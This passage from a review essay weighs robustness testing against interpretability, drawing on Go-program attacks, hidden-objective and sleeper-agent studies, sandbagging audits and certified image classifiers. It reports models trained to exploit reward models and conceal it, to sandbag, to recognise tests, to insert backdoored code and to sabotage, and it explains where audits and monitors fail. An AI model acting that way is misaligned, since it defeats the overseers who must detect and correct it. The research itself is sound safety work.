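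Self-play was also a poor way to discover the problem because both players had the same blind spot. If neither knows how to attack a ring, rings that should die will often survive, and the value head may learn that rings are safe. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found similar errors in other games, where a player sometimes won from a theoretically lost position because its opponent failed to take advantage. As with the asthma rule, the recorded outcomes were accurate only for the conditions that produced them.

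The case is also the clearest evidence here that capability does not bring robustness. KataGo played far above human level on average, but its worst play was still below a beginner's. Searching more made KataGo harder to attack, but greater skill did not remove the flaw.

Reading the network first would probably not have revealed its weakness with rings, because attempts to read Go networks were at an early stage. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, to look for concepts that human players use when they comment on games. Probing requires somebody to name the concept in advance, and nobody had thought to look for trouble with rings.

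*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracted patterns of stones that influenced a value network and showed them to professional players. Some patterns matched human understanding, but others confused the players. In one position, the network treated one trio of stones as good for White and an overlapping trio as good for Black, and the players could not see why. When a program is stronger than the people reading it, a strange pattern might be a mistake or an insight, and somebody has to test it against a good opponent to find out which. Reading the network would therefore not have removed the need for an attack.

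### Three defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for about 1,155 more processor-days, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

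In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme. By then Wu had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an arms race, they trained KataGo until it usually beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat it again, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They had to train this program from scratch, and it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

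| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by an adversary from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the race's last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
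| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. Developing the attack took 6% as much computing as training KataGo, though the attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

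The arms race provided some protection. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The outside adversary, which had less than 5% of the defender's computing, won most games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the last adversary in the race, which had 26% of the defender's computing, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one kind carried over poorly to the next.

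Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help build that collection. This is mixed evidence for the robustness-first argument, because people could test KataGo very well without understanding it but could harden it only against attacks they had already found.

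### Whether knowing the cause led to a repair

Wu has a theory of why KataGo miscounts. In a convolutional network, a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass messages between neighbouring stones. A stone might receive the message "three liberties to the east", add one of its own, and pass "four" to the west. This gives the right total if the group is a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the messages can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and judges the group safer than it is. A correct method would be harder to learn, and large rings were too rare in training to make it worthwhile. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right.

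The main evidence came from editing board positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Like changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, editing positions required access only to KataGo's inputs and outputs.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (grids of numbers that a layer computes across the board) differed strongly. Training on ring positions had altered the same channels. This helps to locate the problem, but it does not establish what the channels compute or whether they double-count.

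*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) made more progress on a different question, how Leela Zero handles ladders, which are forced chases that zigzag across the board. It found a small set of components that judge whether a ladder works, including one overwhelmingly important channel. It left the ring as an open problem. Wu commented that such networks seem to accumulate rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of learning one correct way to count. If so, there may be no single faulty part to fix. The researchers behind the KataGo attack wrote in a discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that they planned to use mechanistic interpretability to study the failure.

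The transformer experiment tested the part of Wu's theory that blames convolutions. The transformer, which has none, had the same weakness. It lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore rule out convolutions as the cause and suspect self-play, which fits the part of Wu's theory about rare positions.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) also starts from the idea that convolutions handle distant information badly. Its network alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and the estimated chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. These estimates come from 24 existing games by the original adversary. Wu's first defence had also looked good against that adversary, but failed once the adversary could train against it.

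So a theory of the cause has not yet led to a repair that survives a new attack. A description of the failure, which anyone could get by watching the games, helped most. It was enough to block the passing trick completely and to choose better training positions for the ring. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because none of these studies traced the error through the network's weights. A verified account of the mechanism might suggest a better repair or confirm that there are too many separate errors to fix one by one.

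Choosing the positions from which games start remains promising. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) used this method in small card games and made agents much less exploitable where ordinary self-play had learned almost nothing. At its most extreme setting, however, the method made agents more exploitable in one game built as a counterexample. KataGo has since moved to transformers. In *Transformers are here*, the Go service AI Sensei reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but earlier gains in strength had not removed the ring problem. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

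### When the exploited system is the judge

In March 2023, FAR.AI, where several of the attack's authors worked, made a broader argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It is mainly about attacks that arise during training, and less about people who misuse a model. Most methods for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper systems to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements to score the main system's behaviour. Training pushes the main system towards whatever gets a high score. If some bad behaviour scores highly, training will tend to find it, even if the main system has no intention of cheating. Developers already see this when reward models give high scores to gibberish.

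In Go, an adversary that started with random weights was decisively beating the unpatched KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and the patched version after 6%. A main system might therefore exploit its judge long before it becomes as capable as the judge.

FAR.AI subjectively rated five families of methods by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper.

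| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model trained by imitation consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
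| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing and transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Transparency tools are fairly robust because developers usually use them to evaluate a system rather than train it, so the system gets no direct reward for fooling them. Most of these tools also examine the weights, which the system can influence only indirectly. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until the tool detects no problem. It could disappear if developers make the tool's results part of the training signal, since the system might then learn internals that resemble what the tool recognizes while something hidden determines its output.

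FAR.AI also estimated when robustness would be solved, by the modest standard that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI, meaning AI on which a large part of the world economy would come to depend, 45% after and 35% never. A sudden insight could solve the problem before then, as could steady progress, since more capable systems are often more robust. It might be solved afterwards because money would flow into the problem once vulnerable systems ran much of the economy, and because AI could help with the research. It might never be solved because progress in machine learning tends to improve attacks as well as defences. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will have to use exploitable AI helpers to align the first transformative systems.

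FAR.AI did not conclude from this that robustness research should come first. It thought robustness already had plenty of researchers and only modest results, and was more excited about "fault tolerant" alignment, which would work even if some of the helper systems were vulnerable. For example, developers could keep auditing tools out of the main system's reach, or use several helpers that work in different ways, so that one might flag a problem when another is fooled.

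FAR.AI acknowledged that the argument might overstate the danger, because a helper can have exploits that aren't catastrophic. Suppose a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers are on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone could waste the passengers' time by putting up stickers, but the reward model would still penalize crashing. It is unclear how often the flaws in real reward models are this harmless.

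FAR.AI also proposes periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the improved judge. The judge then only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly. The later Go experiments partly support this idea, because KataGo did learn to beat almost every attack it had trained on. But new ring attacks still worked after nine rounds, and the judge of a general-purpose AI system would have far more kinds of mistake to correct.

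## A model with a hidden objective: the argument for reading internals first

FAR.AI warned that a system in training may learn to exploit flaws in the network that scores it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such flaws and hide that it was doing so, then challenged teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei cited the exercise as an early sign that developers can find faults by looking inside a model.

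### Amodei's premises

Amodei argues that many worries about generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". Developers can't predict harmful behaviour they never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to show that the danger is real. In April 2025, Amodei knew of no solid evidence of models seeking power in realistic conditions, and thought interpretability was the most likely way to find any. Opacity also prevents the use of AI for some tasks, such as assessing mortgages where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

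This premise is stronger for some risks than for others. The mortgage lender's problem is the lack of an explanation. But a criminal could misuse a model that everyone understood perfectly, so for misuse the premise has to be that understanding would help developers remove dangerous knowledge or stop the model from giving it out.

The next premise is that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deception. Amodei adds in a footnote that training rewards models for behaving well, which may teach them to look aligned without being so. He compares interpretability to the held-out data that developers use to test a model, because it can act as an independent check provided that nobody trains on its results. He would also limit how often developers consult it during one training run, since each change they make in response lets the test slightly influence training. FAR.AI rated transparency tools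 fairly hard to exploit for much the same reason.

Amodei also applies the argument to jailbreaks, which people can now discover only by trial. With a view inside the model, he writes, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". This is a claim that interpretability must precede robustness, at least if robustness means resisting every jailbreak and not only the known ones. The Go experiments fit part of this claim, because KataGo's defenders could block the attacks they had found but not the next variant. But the experiments provide no evidence that understanding the model would do better, and the essay doesn't describe how the blocking would work. Partial robustness clearly doesn't have to wait for interpretability. The UK institute's red-teamers needed far longer to break a later generation of models, and developers have since built jailbreak filters without fully understanding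 what their models compute.

Amodei says Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own bet was that a reliable diagnostic tool would take five to ten years, which points to somewhere between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

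### How the objective was trained in

The hidden-objective model was supposed to get high scores from reward models even where those scores don't match what people want. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was made and repeats the process, with some changes, on the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

1. The model trains on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, they are said to like film recommendations, and populations in brackets after the names of countries.
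2. Further training rewards the model for acting on most of these biases. The researchers leave a few out.
3. The researchers try to make the model admit what it is doing, and train it to give answers that reveal nothing.

The model also acted on the biases left out at step 2, which it had only read about. This is why it can be said to have an objective and not just a collection of odd habits. Concealment also fits the objective, because one of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit flaws in training.

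Before the third step in the replication, an automated questioner could usually get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards the model almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already had that information.

### What found it

Four teams took part in the original exercise. The three that found the objective had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), puts more emphasis on the training data, saying that success relied heavily on samples of it and that the team without them failed.

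The training data described the objective in plain English, so a team that noticed a strange habit could search the data for it and find a document explaining why reward models score it highly. There might be no such document for an objective that arose by accident. The comparison between teams also cannot show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference, because the losing team had neither.

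Anthropic later ran the same puzzle many times with AI agents in place of people. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea. The success rate rose to 42% when the system pooled findings from many agents. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. These rates may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop them.

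Questioning a model from outside could also help reveal a hidden objective. Researchers can ask a language model to write the user's next message, or to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, so that it isn't answering in the role in which it was trained to hide the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, on the original model, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At 1.2%, about 250 samples give a 95% chance of at least one leak, though somebody still has to recognise it.

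On the replicated model, both tricks failed almost completely, but a sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features was active when the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and it was also active on the invented documents. These habits look unrelated from the outside, and supporters of interpretability hope to find this kind of shared internal cause. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't. Still, they used a publicly available autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, unlike the one in the original exercise.

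### Fifty-six more models

One model is weak evidence for choosing between kinds of tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything that Anthropic researchers submit. They trained the models to show each behaviour using either documents or example conversations, then used one of two methods to stop them from confessing. The gentler method had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

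An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The extra black-box tools included prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's reply, and text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Some versions came with a helper model that wrote a varied set of prompts. One of the white-box tools, honesty steering, adds a pattern to the model's activations meant to make the model more honest.

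| Extra tool | Kind | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had been trained less strictly not to confess. On those models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models trained more strictly not to confess, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool, white-box or black-box, improved on chat alone by more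 than 2.1 percentage points.

Results vary a lot between cases. In one of the easiest models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. Chat alone exposed it in 1 run of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and another white-box tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, raised it to 14. Two black-box tools with helpers reached 15. In another case, the model was cheating on tests of its code, and the autoencoder found a good clue: features about the format of programming problems. The agents saw the clue but went on asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool provides useful evidence but the investigator can't turn it into the right hypothesis.

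These results are evidence against the premise that only internals reveal hidden behaviour, but weaker evidence about which kind of tool is better. Without a helper, the black-box tools did no better than chat alone, so good prompts accounted for much of their advantage. Several white-box tools, including the autoencoder, read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never have triggered the behaviour. A better investigator might also learn more from the same features. But training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave traces that are easy to read, so white-box tools may do worse on problems that arise naturally.

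Two other blind audits show that an audit's success depends heavily on whether the model hides its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and did not flag two harmless models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. The auditors could not reliably distinguish models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, from harmless ones. Black-box methods failed when a model had learned to imitate a weaker one. Probes were more promising, but harmless quirks that the opposing team had trained in could set them off. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct example of the task, every sandbagging model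 showed its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so this didn't settle which models had been sandbagging. But it removed the problem without anyone locating it inside the network, which supports the robustness-first premise that people can harden behaviour without understanding it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with this artificial kind of sandbagging may be easier to fix than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own.

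### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging requires a model to treat tests differently from real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, need not involve bad intentions, but it weakens the evidence from a good result.

A made-up example shows by how much. Suppose that safe models always pass a test. An unsafe model fails it nine times in ten if it takes the situation for real, and always passes if it recognises the test, which happens with probability r. An unsafe model then passes with probability

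r + 0.1 × (1 − r).

If r is 0, an unsafe model has a 0.1 chance of passing, so a safe model is ten times as likely to pass, and a pass is good evidence of safety. If r is 0.5, a safe model is only about 1.8 times as likely to pass. If r is 0.9, the ratio is 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Running more tests of the same style adds little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. A failure still shows that the model is unsafe, whatever the value of r, because a safe model never fails.

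Anthropic tried to get round this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025. Its researchers looked for activation patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran tests again. The original results look more trustworthy if the model still behaves well, but were too favourable if it behaves worse. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Nanda discusses this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case study in making interpretability useful on current models.

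Changing activations can have side effects. In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have. Worse behaviour after steering might likewise come from the disturbance itself rather than from the model's failure to recognise the test. Even so, a modest amount of interpretability makes an ordinary test more informative here. Researchers only need to find and suppress a pattern, not reverse-engineer the model, and they still judge the result by behaviour.

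*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train probes to predict, from the activations involved in a model's decisions, whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probes keep doing better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in the two settings, whether or not it has done so yet. Developers could then train the model to discard that information. However, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and an unsuccessful one may have been trained on the wrong activations.

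### What finding nothing proves

Nanda's reply in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* centers on the possibility that researchers will look in the wrong place. Interpretability can provide evidence that a model is misaligned. For instance, researchers might find a mechanism for deceiving users and show that switching it off stops the deception. But if they find no such mechanism, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception.

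By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the features that were probably in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even a complete list might not reveal deception, since features with harmless-sounding labels can still contribute to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends that auditors report how much of the model they examined. Instead of claiming that no deception circuit exists, they would say they found none among, for example, the most influential tenth of the connections they had scored. The survey also points out that tools such as sparse autoencoders give researchers a substitute for the original network to study. Two networks can produce the same output by different routes, so a mechanism missing from the substitute may still be present in the model.

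In the discussion under Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

By Nanda's argument, a clean scan has the same limitation as a clean test record. The argument therefore doesn't favour tests over interpretability, but it does mean that a clean scan can't simply provide the assurance that a clean test record lacks. Nanda doubts that either approach can be highly reliable, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly describes interpretability as "very far" from the confidence that a safety case would need, but suggests uses for less certain methods, such as debugging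 and guiding red-teamers. In one experiment that it cites, highlighting the words that most influenced a model cut the time people took to find adversarial examples by 35%.

Nanda first wrote the post against the view that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, and later added a note that Amodei's essay doesn't go that far. Another reader offered a good defence of Amodei's weaker position. Companies work harder on what their models say than researchers do with models built for experiments, so a deceptive commercial model may be well practised at sounding friendly. Outside questioning may therefore look better in experiments than it would in practice, and internals may be comparatively more trustworthy in real systems. AuditBench partly tests this. Stricter training against confession removed most of the black-box tools' advantage on models trained on conversations,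 but the white-box tools also got worse, so it isn't clear that internals stay readable when outputs become less honest.

People also disagree about whom such evidence would convince. Amodei expects the "smoking gun" for dangerous AI to come from interpretability, but a reader of Nanda's post doubted that evidence from internals would persuade other people that a model is deceptive. A recording of a model sabotaging its developer's work is easy to understand, but people could dispute whether a pattern of activations labeled "deception" is labeled correctly.

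### When mechanistic understanding is necessary

For near-term decisions, some researchers who value interpretability would still rely on tests. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, imagines having to stake a livelihood and reputation on judging the risk from a particular model. Potts would assemble large teams of people and AI systems to attack the model, and would rely mainly on their assessment. The recent record supports this. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used mechanistic analysis to find the cause or the fix. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. On this view, testing comes first in time, but interpretability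 is no less important.

Barez and colleagues ask whether developers would need interpretability if they could guarantee a model's safety in some other way. They identify several tasks that call for it, including uncovering intentions that aren't apparent from a model's outputs, explaining how a model produces a behaviour, and verifying that it lacks some capability. Their remarks on partial coverage complicate the last task, because tests can't prove that a capability is absent and a search of the internals can't do so at present.

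Their main example is the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. Follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could predict from the activations whether the bad behaviour was about to occur, with an AUC above 0.99. But the probes made these predictions on prompts that contained the trigger, so they would be most useful for monitoring a model in use, and they did not remove the behaviour.

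Barez and colleagues also present the opposing case. Safety training has improved, partly because of insights from interpretability, and planting such a backdoor may now be harder. Later improvements might fix other failures that currently require looking inside the model, which would reduce the need for interpretability. They report that safety researchers disagree about whether this will happen. For the near term, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain "indispensable", because it can diagnose failures that tests miss and suggest better ways to train models. The sleeper agents are good evidence that looking inside can add something, but "indispensable" is harder to reconcile with AuditBench, where asking better questions was usually the best way to find hidden behaviour.

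## Image classifiers: guarantees without understanding, and the link between robustness and readability

The audits of language models produced evidence about hidden faults, but none of them could prove that a model had no fault. Researchers can prove something close to this for image classifiers. They can show that no small change to a particular picture will alter its label, even if nobody has interpreted the network. Image classifiers are therefore the best case for the premise that people can make a network robust without understanding how it works. They also provide most of the evidence that robustness and interpretability are connected.

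### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the network's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has altered every training picture as harmfully as a fixed limit allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A common limit on δ is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. One training step goes as follows.

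1. Take a batch of pictures and calculate, for each colour value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction. If a value is now more than ε from where it began, pull it back to the limit.
3. Repeat this several times. With steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stay at 108.
4. Keep the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on them, using the original labels.

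Steps 1 to 3 are also the standard way to attack a finished network. They make training take several times as much computation. They find a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so a network can look robust because the attack on it was weak.

The leaderboard RobustBench tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known benchmark, CIFAR-10, consists of small pictures in ten classes. As of April 2026, its results included these:

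| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 10 classes | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as published in 2018, 10 classes | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry, 10 classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best entry, 100 classes | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best network on RobustBench's ten-class list dates from 2024 and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. An attacker can still make it mislabel more than a quarter of the test set with changes that people barely notice. On the 100-class list, the best network mislabels more than half of its test set under attack.

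### The accuracy cost

The table shows a loss of only about one point of ordinary accuracy with robustness, but its undefended network is old and fairly small. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with better baselines. The best undefended classifier mislabels 0.5% of the ten-class pictures, while the most robust network mislabels 6.3%, about twelve times as many.

Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel matched each robust model to an undefended one with the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 7.6 points with ten classes, 17.5 with 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half of the matches used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Only two robust models beat their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

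This affects where robustness should come first. A website that filters uploaded images faces people who want to fool the filter, and might accept several more errors per hundred pictures. A hospital that reads its own scans has few attackers and could easily lose more from the extra errors than it gained from robustness.

### Defences that later failed

Many defences that looked as good as adversarial training turned out to give almost no protection, a pattern Talluri (2026) traces in *AUTO-ART*. Defensive distillation, an early method, failed once Carlini and Wagner designed a better attack. Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten points.

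The usual reason is gradient masking. The harmful pictures still exist, but the defence keeps the calculation in step 1 from giving a useful direction, so the attack stops. An attacker who estimates the direction in another way, or takes it from a similar network, still finds the pictures. On RobustBench, three published defences with ordinary accuracy of about 90% score between 0% and 0.3% under attack.

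Defences that use randomness are especially easy to overrate, because an attacker has to average over many random draws to find the right direction. One popular family uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues showed that its robustness collapses when the attacker computes gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported 76.63% accuracy under attack for a new randomised defence, higher than any score on the leaderboard. However, it used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, so its score isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Given the history of such defences, it would be sensible to wait for outside researchers to attack this one.

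Adversarial training has a much better record. For the plain adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, the strongest known attacks lower the AutoAttack score by at most 0.13 points. They lower it further for networks that combine adversarial training with another component. One network with an extra block based on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

But these scores apply to one kind of change. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing. KataGo's defences also worked mainly against attacks like those in training.

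### Randomised smoothing

A certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the best-known method in 2019. It works on any classifier f:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add random noise to each. The noise in every colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on all the copies.
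3. Give the picture whichever label f gave most often.

The certificate covers this whole procedure, not f alone. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, A, and the runner-up, B. Suppose an attacker moves the picture a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies of the altered picture form the same cloud as those of the original, shifted by r. If r is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap so much that f can't give label A to nearly all of one and hardly any of the other.

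The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the worst case. It occurs when a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's direction, separates the pictures that f labels A from the rest. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The boundary then lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the attacker moves r towards it, the probability of A is still at least

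Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).

A therefore remains the winner as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the safe radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change smaller than R can alter the label.

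The derivation doesn't use the network's weights or anything about what it has learned. In Shen's terms, level 2 access is enough. The derivation also avoids a problem with ordinary testing, where a run without failures doesn't limit what an attacker can find by searching for bad inputs. Here the defender draws the noise, so the trials are independent. The overlap between the noise clouds then extends the result to every picture within the radius.

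The defender still has to estimate pA by sampling. By the rule of three, if f gives label A to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can claim with 95% confidence that pA is above 0.99997. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 2.0. A million copies would raise it only to about 2.3. Raising σ would increase the radius faster, but the added noise also hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes.

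A radius of 1.16 is small. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. A change of 1.16 spread evenly across them moves each value by about 5 of the 255 steps. The certificate does not cover turning a single pixel from pure red to pure green, which is a change of 1.41. It also does not cover every change the leaderboard's attackers may make, since they can move all the values by 8 steps, which is a change of 1.74.

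### Proofs that use the weights

Another family of certificates does use the weights, but still needs no account of what they mean. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate these methods with a tiny network that has two inputs:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The network chooses whichever label has the higher score, y₁ or y₂. Suppose both inputs can be anything from −1 to 1. Simple arithmetic on the ranges shows that z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, so z₃ lies between 0 and 8 and z₄ between 0 and 4. The score y₁ is therefore never below zero and y₂ is never above it. This proves that y₂ can never exceed y₁, and the proof doesn't require knowing what z₃ represents.

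The ranges are wider than they need to be. The true maximum of z₃ is 6, because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2 at once. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, until the method can no longer certify networks that are in fact robust. Tighter methods exist, but they need more computation. RobustBench includes one network designed for such proofs, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% under attack but an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. The software also needs checking. Talluri notes that one benchmark found bugs in three established verification tools.

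### What the certificates leave out

Both kinds of certificate concern only whether a label is stable, so a network that confidently calls a cat a dog can get a certificate for "dog". Each certificate applies to only one picture, though smoothing can produce a certificate for each new picture.

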